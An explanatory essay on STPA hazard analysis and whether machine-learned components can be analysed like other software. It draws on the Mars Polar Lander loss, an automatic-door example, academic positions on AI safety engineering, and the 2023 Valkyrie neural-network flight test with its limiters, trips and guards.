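# System-level hazard analysis and the case for treating learned components like other software

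## Hazards, component failures and the control loop

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a system could do harm, preferably before anyone builds it. Engineers developed most of the standard methods from the late 1940s to the 1960s for missiles, aircraft and chemical plants, and these methods deal mainly with parts that break. System-level hazard analysis starts from the observation that many accidents happen while every part works as specified. Its best-known form is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based on her theory of accidents. Cars, drones and warehouse robots now contain parts that engineers train on data instead of programming by hand. Some engineers hold that STPA can treat these parts like other software, so machine learning doesn't need its own safety paradigm.

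### Loss, hazard and failure

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as losing something that stakeholders are unwilling to lose, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission or private data. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The distinction matters because designers control the system but seldom its surroundings. For example, a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state whether or not the wind carries the material to a town, because engineers can work to prevent the release but can't control the wind.

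A safety requirement states what the system, or one of its parts, must or must never do to prevent a hazard. Leveson and Thomas derive the first requirements by inverting each hazard. For example, the hazard "aircraft come too close to each other" becomes the requirement "aircraft must keep a minimum distance".

A component fails when it does not do what its specification says it should do. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) concludes that nothing can fail if nobody has stated or assumed any requirement. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is a different property, the absence of losses.

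The Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999, was unsafe even though its parts were reliable. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the landing sensors produced spurious signals. This noise was normal for the hardware, but the software requirements did not include it. As specified, the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. A gas heater valve that springs shut whenever its electronics lose power can be unreliable but safe. It may fail every week and leave the house cold, but no gas escapes. Reliability and safety can even conflict. Leveson points out that a stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse.

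### Methods built around failure

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to help prevent an accidental launch of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through the events that could cause it, joining them with AND or OR, until each branch ends in the failure of a single part. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces a tree from the Bell study for a hot-water tank. The tank ruptures if its relief valve fails to lift AND at least one of three other failures occurs: the temperature device does not trigger the controller, the controller does not trigger the gas valve, or the gas valve does not close. An analyst who knows the failure rates can compute the probability of the top event. Suppose the relief valve fails once in 1,000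 demands and each of the other three once in 100. If the failures are independent, the tank ruptures in about 3 of 100,000 demands. But independence is a large assumption, as the Challenger space shuttle showed: engineers had counted the two O-rings in a booster joint as redundant, and the same cold affected both.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the parts and the ways each can fail, then works out the cause and effect of each failure. For example, dirt might make a water valve stick closed, which cuts off the supply, or corrosion might make it stick open, which causes a false trip. Some versions also rate severity and probability so that engineers can deal with the worst failures first. The resulting table is useful for finding weak parts, but it leaves out combinations of failures because each row begins with a single one. The analyst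 also spends as much effort on harmless failures as on dangerous ones.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry and starts from deviations. A team goes through the plant drawings section by section with a list of guidewords: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than. It combines each guideword with a quantity such as flow, pressure or temperature, then looks for causes and consequences. For example, "no flow" in a cooling line might result from a closed valve and lead to an overheated reactor. A deviation need not involve a broken part, so HAZOP covers more hazards than fault trees or FMEA. But because the team measures deviations against the intended design, it can miss flaws in the intention.

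Software fits badly into an analysis based on component failures because a program does not wear out. It does what its programmers wrote, and it contributes to accidents when what they wrote is wrong for the situation. According to Thomas, analysts often leave software out of the fault tree or include it only as a single box labeled "software failure".

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson (2004) argued that chains of failure events explain accidents well in fairly simple physical systems but poorly in the systems engineers have built since the Second World War. Her alternative, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident happens because the system did not enforce a necessary limit on its behaviour. A broken part can cause this, but so can a missing requirement or a late signal.

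The basic unit is the feedback loop. A controller, either a person or a machine, sends commands to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the process and its surroundings. These assumptions are beliefs in a person and the values of variables in a program. The controller's algorithm, or the person's judgement, selects the next command based on this model. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, borrows four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of it.

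Two controllers of the same process can have different process models. When an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, its wheels hydroplaned, and the signals that normally indicate a landing did not appear. The pilots knew they had landed and commanded reverse thrust. In the software's process model, the aircraft was still in the air, where reverse thrust is dangerous, so the software blocked the command. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Leveson uses this accident in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* as an example of wrong feedback leading to a wrong process model.

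Engineers draw all the loops of a system in one diagram, the control structure, which shows the controllers, the controlled processes, the commands and the feedback. Controllers with more authority are placed higher on the page, so commands point down and feedback points up. The diagram can extend upwards to managers and regulators. It shows functions, and an arrow means only that a channel exists. Engineers use the analysis to find out whether anyone obeys a command and whether the feedback is true.

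### The four steps of STPA, on an automatic door

A hypothetical example is a sliding door at a clinic entrance, a simpler version of the train door that Thomas analyzed in 2012. A motor moves the door, a motion sensor covers the opening, and a small computer commands the door to open and close. A wire also runs from the fire alarm to the computer.

The first step is to define losses and hazards. The loss is injury to a person. One hazard (H1) is that the door closes on someone in the opening; another (H2) is that people cannot get out through the door in an emergency. A broken sensor is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. An analyst who writes causes down this early tends to overlook the less obvious ones.

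Next the analyst draws the control structure. The computer is the controller and the moving door is the controlled process. The computer receives the door's position and the sensor signal as feedback, and the alarm as a further input. The caretaker is above the computer in this structure, and can switch the computer off and see a status lamp. The computer's process model needs at least two variables, one for whether the opening is occupied and one for whether there is an emergency.

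In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four types of unsafe control actions, which are commands that are hazardous in a given context.

| Type | Example for the clinic door | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Command missing | The computer does not give the open command while the fire alarm is sounding | H2 |
| Command given | The computer gives the close command while a person is in the opening | H1 |
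| Command mistimed | The computer gives the open command a minute after the fire alarm starts | H2 |
| Wrong duration | The computer stops the open command during an alarm when the gap is still too narrow for a wheelchair | H2 |

The context has to describe the real state of the world. An analyst should write "while a person is in the opening" rather than "while the sensor wrongly reports an empty opening", because the sensor error is a cause and belongs to the next step. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but this applies only to the ways a command can be unsafe. The analyst can still miss a context, and one who never thinks of wheelchairs will leave out the last row.

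Thomas formalized this step so that a program can do part of it. Each candidate is a combination of a controller S, a type T (given or not given), a command CA and a context C, where a context fixes a value for every variable that appears in the hazards. The clinic door has two variables with two values each, so there are four contexts and, with two commands and two types, sixteen candidates. The engineers strike out the harmless ones before they look at timing. They can also use the list to find contradictions. Let R(S, CA, C) mean that controller S must give command CA in context C. R must be false if giving the command there causes a hazard, and true if withholding it does. If both cause a hazard, no control algorithm is safe and the designers have to change something else. This happens with the train door when a fire breaks out on a moving train, because opening the doors is dangerous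 and so is shutting the passengers in. Thomas resolves the conflict outside the door controller, by assuming that passengers can walk through to the next carriage.

The last step is to trace the scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action. A close command could come while a person is in the opening because of a component failure, such as a dead sensor whose signal line reads "clear". Or the programmers may have written the program to close the door after six seconds whatever the sensor reports. The command could also come when the sensor, program and motor all meet their specifications. For example, a patient stops in the opening to look for an appointment card, the motion sensor registers no motion, the process model changes to "clear", and the door closes. The analyst also looks for correct commands that have no effect, such as an open command during a fire when the caretaker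 has bolted the door for the night.

Each scenario yields requirements. The sensor must detect people who stand still, and the computer must treat a lost signal as "occupied". *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the train door, allows for rules like the second by giving every variable in the process model the additional value "unknown". The scenario of the undetected person is also realistic. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis that applies STPA to the Tokaido Shinkansen, Japan's busiest high-speed line, identifies a departure at which nothing detects a passenger between the train doors and the platform doors.

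STPA's advantage over older methods is less settled than its advocates sometimes suggest. The handbook reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many others. Leveson is more careful about HAZOP in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), where she writes that very few scientific comparisons exist. The best one she cites is from a fertilizer plant. An expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions before the plant started up, but missed that a seal-gas valve had to shut when one of the reactors tripped, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size later found the problem in less than half the time, using the same design information and without knowing about the fire. This is good evidence, but it covers only one plant and is reported by Leveson, who invented STPA.

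### Where a learned component sits

Suppose the clinic replaces the motion sensor with a camera and a neural network that reports whether anyone is in the opening. The network is a learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The engineers collect images, label each one "occupied" or "clear", and run a procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible. They train the network because nobody knows how to write a rule that detects a person from the brightness of a million pixels.

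The specification of such a part consists of a written requirement and a dataset. The requirement is to report "occupied" whenever any part of a person is in the opening. The dataset has to convey what the requirement leaves out, which is what people look like to this camera. If the images show few small children and nobody behind a large parcel, the requirement covers these cases but the dataset hardly does. It then becomes hard to say what counts as a component failure. A network that misses a child behind a parcel violates the requirement, but nothing in it has broken, no line of code is faulty, and it may still meet the accuracy target that its engineers set on their test images. To decide what the images must cover, engineers need the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work (for a road vehicle, the roads, weather, speeds and traffic).

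A learned component can supply the control loop's process model or act as its controller. In the clinic, the network supplies the process model by reporting "occupied" or "clear", and ordinary code selects the command. Engineers could instead train a network to turn camera images directly into open and close commands, which would make it the controller. In larger systems, the difference is often hard to see. In his 2024 slides, Thomas draws Baidu's Apollo self-driving software as a single controller, with the vehicle below it, safety drivers above it and a separate monitor beside it. To see which part detects pedestrians and which part plans the path, an analyst has to draw the loops inside that controller.

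When the learned component supplies the process model, its typical fault is a perception error, meaning a false, missing or late description of the surroundings produced from sensor data. For the clinic door, the first three steps of STPA give the same results whether a motion sensor or a network monitors the opening. The results differ in the fourth step, where the analyst has to explain why the feedback was wrong. A motion sensor gives wrong feedback because of dirt, a loose wire or a known limit of the device. With a network, the cause may be that certain people were rare in the training images, and the engineers may learn this only after the door has closed on one of them.

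Makers of such systems increasingly present their reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. STPA can identify the hazards and requirements for that argument, but the evidence that a network meets its requirement must come from other sources, mainly tests on data.

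## The argument that learned components need no new safety paradigm

Leveson uses Mars Polar Lander, lost on 3 December 1999, as an example of an unsafe system with reliable parts. The lander contained no learned component, so its loss shows what treating a component "like other software" can and cannot achieve when no machine learning is involved.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board to find the cause. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board inferred what happened from the design and ground tests. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board considered 33 ways the mission could have failed and judged seven plausible. It had little doubt that an early shutdown of the engines was the cause.

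Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software shut them down as soon as one sensor signalled contact. The unfolding legs triggered the false signal about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. In most ground tests the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one shorter than 10 never does. Between those lengths, the result depends on timing, and a signal of 12 milliseconds covers two readings about one time in five. A false signal from one leg was enough for the software to register a touchdown. Engineers later unfolded the legs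 of a sister spacecraft twice at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more.

The software recorded the touchdown in a flag, a true-or-false variable, and never cleared it. It also checked whether any sensor was stuck, but only at 40 metres, about a minute after the false signal had ended.

| Moment | Sensor reading | Touchdown flag | Result of sensor check | Shutdown allowed |
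|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs spring open, about 1,500 m | Contact, for a few milliseconds | Becomes true | Not yet made | No |
| Rest of the parachute descent | No contact | Still true | Not yet made | No |
| Radar detects 40 m | No contact | Still true | Sensor good | Yes, and the engines stop |

At 40 metres, the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second. Without engines, it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4. Engineers corrected the fault in the sister spacecraft with one line of code that set the flag back to false.

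JPL's board traced the fault to a sentence that engineers left out when they transferred a paragraph from the system requirements to the software specification. The paragraph required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This kept the load on the processor constant, because jumps in the load had caused trouble on other missions. The omitted sentence prohibited the software from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the engineers later changed to 40. The engineers had meant it as protection against failed sensors and false signals, but they had not written the reason down, so a reader could easily miss its importance.

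The programmers therefore worked from a specification that called for a landing signal after two positive readings from any sensor not marked as bad. Their code met that specification but violated the requirements for the whole system, so the popular description of the accident, that the software met its requirements, is true only of the specification. JPL's board describes the problem as a software error, while Leveson describes it as a flaw in the requirements.

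Testing did not reveal the fault because the test engineers derived their cases from the specification that lacked the sentence. A test of the complete lander in June 1998 might have exposed it, but the sensors were wired wrongly and no signal reached the software. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. A test in June 1997 had shown the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend when the programmers reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. No one found the fault until after the loss, when an engineer testing the sister spacecraft pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the software shut down the engines anyway.

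The accident is weaker evidence against the older methods than Leveson suggests. NASA had lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, that September, and JPL responded by asking more than 50 senior specialists to check the coming landing. Their fault tree included an early touchdown signal. They did not pursue it because Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described the software's design and testing in a way that satisfied them. A failure-based method had found the dangerous scenario, but the specialists lacked an accurate account of how the software behaved. The board recommended more fault tree analysis, done earlier and by the project's own engineers.

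### Four premises

The argument that leads from such accidents to learned components has four premises:

1. Accidents arise from inadequate control of a system's behaviour.
2. This already holds for ordinary software, which can cause accidents without anything breaking.
3. What matters about a component, as far as safety goes, is what it can command and what constrains it.
4. How engineers produced the component's behaviour, by writing instructions or by training on data, is therefore secondary.

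Leveson supports premise 1 with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. A protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this trapped the gas, and its pressure burst the reactor. The designers and operators also believed that the liquid they used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

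Few engineers would dispute the premise after such a case, partly because it is so broad. STAMP counts a cracked pipe, a missing sentence and a careless regulator all as inadequate control, and it is hard to imagine an accident that would contradict the premise. It is useful if it leads analysts to causes they would otherwise overlook, and that has to be judged by results in practice.

Premise 2 has the better evidence. Mars Polar Lander supports it, and so does an incident that Leveson describes in slides from 2024. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved in the test knew that the software's designers had made it pick another missile whenever the selected one was in a bad position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile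 instead.

Premise 3 concerns a component's place in the control structure rather than its internals. A neural network that finds people in photographs is harmless in a holiday album, but if it controls a clinic's automatic door and fails to detect someone, the door can crush them unless a pressure-sensitive edge stops it. In the lander, the touchdown software could shut down the engines, and once the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, no other check could prevent a mistaken shutdown. JPL's board noted that more robust logic at this point would have improved the chances of surviving a false signal, whatever its cause.

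Premise 4 is the disputed one, and the word "secondary" makes it ambiguous. It can mean that training does not affect which commands are hazardous, or that it does not affect how engineers find out whether a component behaves as it should.

### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the conclusion is that system-level hazard analysis works for systems with learned components as it does for other systems. The strong form is that engineers can therefore specify, verify and certify learned components with the methods they use for other software.

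Premises 1 to 3 provide most of the support for the weak form of the argument. As in the clinic door example, the first three steps of STPA give the same results whether or not a component is learned. The weak form needs only one claim from premise 4, that the origin of a behaviour does not affect whether it is hazardous.

The strong form also requires that a component's origin make no difference to two later tasks, specifying what the component must do and showing that it does it. Premises 1 to 3 concern only where danger comes from in a system, so one can accept all of them and still think that a trained network is much harder to verify than a program.

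A variation on the lander example shows where the two forms differ. If the engineers had trained a network to recognise touchdown from vibrations in the legs, the unsafe control action would still be the software commanding shutdown while the lander is above the ground. The obvious constraint would still be to discard every touchdown signal until the radar detects 40 metres. An analyst using STPA would identify both without asking how the detector works, and the constraint would have stopped a false signal from the network as well as one from the magnetic sensors.

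Below 40 metres the constraint no longer helps. The engines must stop within 50 milliseconds after contact, but not before it, so engineers have to show that the detector can tell contact with the ground from engine vibration. With the real software, an engineer could read the code, see that nothing cleared the flag, add a line to clear it, and work through the logic to confirm that an old signal could no longer trigger a shutdown. A network has no such line to add, so the engineers would collect recordings of the cases it got wrong, then retrain and retest it, and the retraining might change answers it used to get right.

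The evidence from such tests is statistical. If a detector makes no mistake in n independent trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it errs in fewer than one landing in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble landings on Mars, which is harder to achieve.

A defender of the strong form can answer that ordinary software is no easier to inspect in practice. Competent people reviewed the lander's short code line by line and missed the fault. JPL's board remarked that reviewers struggle to find logic errors by reading code without a diagram. On this view, programs and networks differ only in degree, and large programs are already almost as hard to inspect as networks.

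The reply has some merit, but it leaves out what happened afterwards. Once the engineers suspected the touchdown code, they could determine exactly what it would do with a signal of any given length. With a large network, engineers can usually observe what it did on the inputs they tried, but they can say much less about what it would do on others. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the opposing case in the older vocabulary of failure, because they see learned components as a large source of component failure. Other critics accept the systems approach in general but object that it gives too little attention to perception errors.

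### What Leveson and Thomas say about AI

Leveson has argued for years that safety engineering must change, so it would be odd to cite her for the view that it can carry on as before. In her 2024 slides, she repeatedly uses the phrase "paradigm change" and argues that engineers cannot extend the traditional methods to modern systems because their underlying assumptions no longer fit. In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Leveson (2020) made a similar argument about software in general, that anyone who uses it to control a potentially unsafe system needs new approaches to software and system engineering. Her 2026 article is a little milder. It still refers to a paradigm change, but it presents the systems approach as an extension of the old assumptions about accidents, which keeps component failure as one cause among others.

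In this argument, "no new paradigm" therefore means only that learned components do not require replacing the systems approach, which is itself new compared with FMEA and fault trees. A company that lists its neural network's failure modes in an FMEA table and assigns a failure rate to each is following the practice that Leveson wants to leave behind, and it cannot cite her in support. Treating learned components "like other software" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because she thinks most engineers handle other software poorly.

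Her published remarks on AI are brief. The 2024 slides list extensions of STPA to new types of technology, such as machine learning, under new research, which suggests she regards the extension as work still to do. In the 2026 article, she predicts in one sentence that AI in process control will make existing problems worse. The sentence appears in a passage about operators, who used to run plants directly and now supervise the automation that runs them. This supervision requires more thought and is hard to capture in written procedures. She is discussing AI's effect on the people around it, and she does not address how engineers should verify a network.

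John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, gives an example in his analysis of Baidu's Apollo driving software. Drawing a control structure for a system that contains learned components is an instance of the weak form and doesn't involve any claim about certifying those components. The strong form is best understood as an inference that readers may draw from Leveson's and Thomas's work, though neither of them draws it in these texts.

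### Carrying system safety over to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, is the fullest attempt to apply Leveson's ideas to AI in general. It draws seven lessons from *Engineering a Safer World* and makes a recommendation for each, usually with an example from recent practice.

| Lesson | Dobbe's example or recommendation |
|---|---|
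| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | A crime-prediction model that passes tests of fairness can still feed discriminatory policing |
| Accidents involve people and institutions as well as machines, and chains of events describe them badly | A Tesla on Autopilot hits a truck in Florida in 2016 |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Dutch authorities use risk scores to look for benefit fraud |
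| Operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Developers release large language models without clear safety requirements |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Organisations should use audits, investigations and incident reports to notice the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Boeing's internal culture contributes to the 737 MAX crashes |

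The Tesla crash shows what the approach adds. The car drove into a truck crossing the highway, and the car's driver died. US investigators found that the car's control system could not identify the crossing truck and had not been designed to, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe draws several constraints from these findings. The maker has to prevent long periods of inattention. It also has to either make sure that the vision system detects predictable situations, such as a crossing truck, or confine the system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

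Confining the system applies premise 3 and requires no insight into the network. Detecting crossing trucks is a requirement on the network itself, and the hazard analysis that produces this requirement doesn't provide a way to meet it. The maker of a car that shares the road with trucks will often need to both confine the system and ensure that the network detects them.

Dobbe's analysis of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal extends the idea of a process model to a government office. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and the Dutch data protection agency concluded that a risk classification system had played a part. Many families fell into heavy debt, and some lost their homes. In Dobbe's analysis, the authorities' process model left out what a wrong accusation does to a household. Had they included it, they would have seen the need for a constraint against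 unjustified accusations and for a proper route of appeal. This analysis applies whether the classifier was trained or written by hand, so the case fits premise 4 well.

Dobbe does not accept the strong form of this argument. He calls it naive to think that the strategies carry over straightforwardly, because AI systems' flexibility and the ways they fail make it hard to write good process models and control structures for them. He also considers it dangerous to rely on a trained model to contain all the safety constraints. In his view, engineers should expect the model to fail and examine the measures that take over when it does. In some cases, the analysis may show that using AI was a bad idea. The chapter's evidence has the usual limits of an argument from past accidents, since Dobbe chose the cases to illustrate the lessons and hindsight makes a missing constraint look obvious. In *AI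 Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, he applies the same position to policy. He welcomes that report's mention of system safety and contrasts Leveson's lessons with the prevailing technical view.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested more directly whether three traits of AI systems would force large changes to STPA: their opacity, the uncertainty about what they can do, and the complexity of what they produce. They followed the handbook to analyze three systems from medicine and creative practice. One used linear regression, one used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and one used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to generate images from text. They concluded that STPA's main concepts and steps readily apply with a few adaptations, which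 they turned into a guideline for analysts without training in system safety.

The linear regression is part of an early-warning system, under development in the Netherlands, that estimates a premature baby's risk of sepsis before doctors suspect it. One unsafe control action might be that the system gives no warning while an infection is developing, which has the same form as the rows for the clinic door. "Loss" needs a wider meaning here than in most engineering. Rismani and colleagues count any case in which someone disregards or violates what a stakeholder values, so psychological harm can be a loss.

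The study gives limited support to the weak form. The researchers carried out the analyses themselves and reflected on the experience, and four people tried out an early draft of the guideline. This shows that analysts can apply STPA to quite different kinds of machine learning, but not whether they find more of the important hazards than they would with another method. The comparison at the fertilizer plant did at least examine that question for HAZOP.

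The choice of cases also complicates premise 4. A linear regression is a learned component, since its weights come from data, but it is easy to inspect. Each weight sets how much one measurement raises or lowers the estimate, and a doctor can check whether that makes sense. Nobody can check an image generator's weights this way. Ordinary verification therefore fails when learned behaviour is too complicated for anyone to read, a problem that training alone does not cause and that hand-written software can also have.

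### Supplements, or a larger break

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), safety engineers at the University of York, take a middle position in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They argue that the established principles of safety engineering still apply to autonomous systems but that the existing methods need supplements, above all where machine learning handles perception or decisions.

McDermid and colleagues see the transfer of judgement from people to machines as the most fundamental challenge. They rank machine learning second, though they call it very important. Driverless trains have run for years on London's Docklands Light Railway with a good safety record, because barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. Cars and factory robots work in less controlled surroundings, towards goals that nobody has fully defined. A person asked to drive from York to London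 fills in thousands of details without being told, but when a machine takes over the drive, the developers have to settle those details in advance. Ranking judgement above machine learning gives premise 4 some support, and the sentence missing from the lander's specification was also a detail that everyone assumed someone else had settled.

Their supplements, however, treat training as a primary concern. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, with a world model that corresponds to STPA's process model. One analysis looks for errors in the world model that could lead to dangerous decisions, using a version of HAZOP adapted to the limits of sensors and the characteristics of learned perception. Another looks for decisions that would be bad even if the world model were perfect. Each learned component then gets its own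 safety case, which feeds into the system's safety case. Developers must derive safety requirements for the component's performance and robustness, then argue that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

No such argument about data exists for an ordinary program, so the York approach in effect accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one. It also departs from Leveson by keeping FMEA and extending it to cover a network that misses an object or misclassifies it. Leveson would see this as a return to the failure-based view. The York engineers keep FMEA for the practical reason that a network in the system will make mistakes, and someone has to work out what each kind of mistake leads to.

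A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, sees a greater need for change. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the committee expects developers to start with existing techniques for managing risk, but holds that machine learning brings enough uncertainty to call for new approaches. It defines risk by the frequency and severity of harm, and safety as risk below the level society tolerates. Engineers identify the hazards, set targets for the parts of the system and present their evidence in a safety case. The committee says this works as long as the system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

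The two sides disagree partly because they define risk differently. Under the committee's definition, engineers can't say whether a system is safe if they can't estimate how often its network errs, so uncertainty about learned components becomes a problem for the whole method. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints and puts little trust in calculated probabilities, so lacking that estimate matters less to her. Her slides cite two evaluations of probabilistic risk assessment in which the results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

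Her definition works best where a control keeps working whatever the network does, as a pressure-sensitive edge on the clinic door would. It is less useful for the imagined touchdown network below 40 metres, where the only control is the detector itself. Engineers have to know how often the detector is wrong to judge how well it works as a control.

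## A neural network flying an uncrewed aircraft, 2023

In July 2023 the US Air Force let neural networks fly a jet drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, after a test team had used STPA to look for hazards in the planned flight. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Ryan Bowers of the 40th Flight Test Squadron and John Thomas, who taught the method, describes the analysis. Unlike the imagined touchdown network on Mars, the Valkyrie's network had other controls around it, and the team analysed those instead of the network.

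### What the agent observed and commanded

Engineers trained the networks, which they call agents, in a simulator using deep reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward. In flight, the agent received the state of the aircraft, the current safety limits and data on external entities. It commanded the throttle, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the acceleration at right angles to the wings in multiples of gravity. The load factor is 1 in level flight and rises when the aircraft pulls up or turns hard. The agent was therefore itself a controller, unlike the clinic's camera network.

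According to the U.S. Air Force, the agents had been through millions of hours of simulation, ten flights on a modified F-16 called the X-62 VISTA, and tests with the Valkyrie's own hardware. Bowers and Thomas still saw three reasons for caution: machine-learned agents are hard to explain, these had learned in simulation and then moved to a real aircraft, and separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before they were combined. The last concern is unrelated to machine learning. Engineers lost a sentence from Mars Polar Lander's specification at the same kind of boundary.

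### Three layers of protection

The test team had protective measures in the aircraft, in the agent's software and in its own procedures.

| Layer | Keeps the agent within limits | Stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Command limiters cut each command to a set minimum and maximum | An automatic trip disables the agent if the aircraft exceeds a speed or altitude limit |
| Agent's software | Engineers trained the agent in simulation to respect the limits | The agent disables itself if the aircraft exceeds a limit |
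| Test procedures | The team holds a briefing on unsafe things the agent might do | The remote pilot can disable the agent at any time, and must do so if the aircraft exceeds a limit |

Once the agent was off, an automatic manoeuvre levelled the aircraft, steadied its speed and gave control to the remote pilot. Other people could step in too. A test conductor could end the test by voice, the autonomy operator who loaded the agent's tasks could switch it off, and a chase pilot was in radio contact with the team.

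These measures differ in strength. Training makes the agent likely to respect a limit but doesn't guarantee that it will. The remote pilot has to notice a problem and react in time. Only the command limiters and the aircraft's own trip work without relying on either the agent or a person.

### A black box that could do anything

The analysis took eleven days over three sessions. In the first four-day session, the participants learned STPA and applied it to the aircraft alone. In the second, they received more training and added the agent to the analysis over five days. They spent the final two days analyzing the agent in greater detail. They focused on how the team would run the test rather than on the internal design of the aircraft or the network. They treated the network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protective measures could handle every situation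 that resulted.

This assumption removes much of the fourth step of STPA, in which the analyst explains why a controller would give an unsafe command. Thomas taught that step with a scenario based on the X-47B, a drone that can land on aircraft carriers. In the scenario, the drone's software aborts a landing when there is too little fuel for another attempt. The analyst can explain that the software has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude and aborts immediately if the estimate is too high. The remote operator could force a landing but delays, expecting the aircraft to land because the fuel is low and a report from the ground describes the crosswind as acceptable. Each part of the explanation identifies something engineers can change, such as the missing crosswind measurement.

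Nobody could give a similar account of what went on inside the Valkyrie's agent. The team did without one by assuming that the agent could issue any command at any moment. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without redoing the analysis, provided that the new version has the same commands and the same protective measures around it. The approach is also demanding, because if some sequence of commands gets past every protective measure, only knowledge of the network could show that the sequence is unlikely, and the team had chosen not to rely on such knowledge.

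### What the team found

The first finding concerned the command limiters, which checked each command separately. Such a limiter replaces a command u with min(max(u, low), high), so the permitted commands form a box with one dimension for each command. Some dangerous combinations are in the corners of the box. For example, aircraft generally tolerate less load while rolling than in a straight pull-up, so a load factor and a roll rate that are each acceptable can be too much together. Engineers could shrink the box to exclude those corners, but they would also lose many harmless combinations.

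The limiters also took no account of earlier commands. Suppose the limit on roll rate is 60 degrees per second, and the agent commands 10 to the right, 15 to the left, 22 to the right, 34 to the left and 51 to the right. Every command is within the limit, but the aircraft rolls more violently each time. The limiter would first act on the sixth command, of about 76, and even then the aircraft could keep rolling from side to side at 60. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres, rather than one that only reduces large commands.

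Such a mechanism is a guard, a separate part that checks a component's outputs while the system runs and overrides unsafe ones. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, planned one for a different Air Force test, in which a network would steer an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. Their guard uses the positions and speeds of both aircraft to select the command closest to the network's own that keeps the two apart and inside their airspace. It has to look ahead because the aircraft can be a permitted distance apart but already closing too fast to avoid a collision.

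The second finding was that the speed and altitude bounds of the Valkyrie's automatic trip were hard to change. Testers would normally want to check such a trip well away from the real limits. If the real floor is 1,500 metres, for example, they might set the trip to 3,000 metres for one flight, descend through that height and see whether the agent switches off. On the Valkyrie, they could test the trip only by flying to the real limits, where a failure would be most dangerous. Bowers and Thomas recommended adjustable limits and asked that testers take part in the design from early on.

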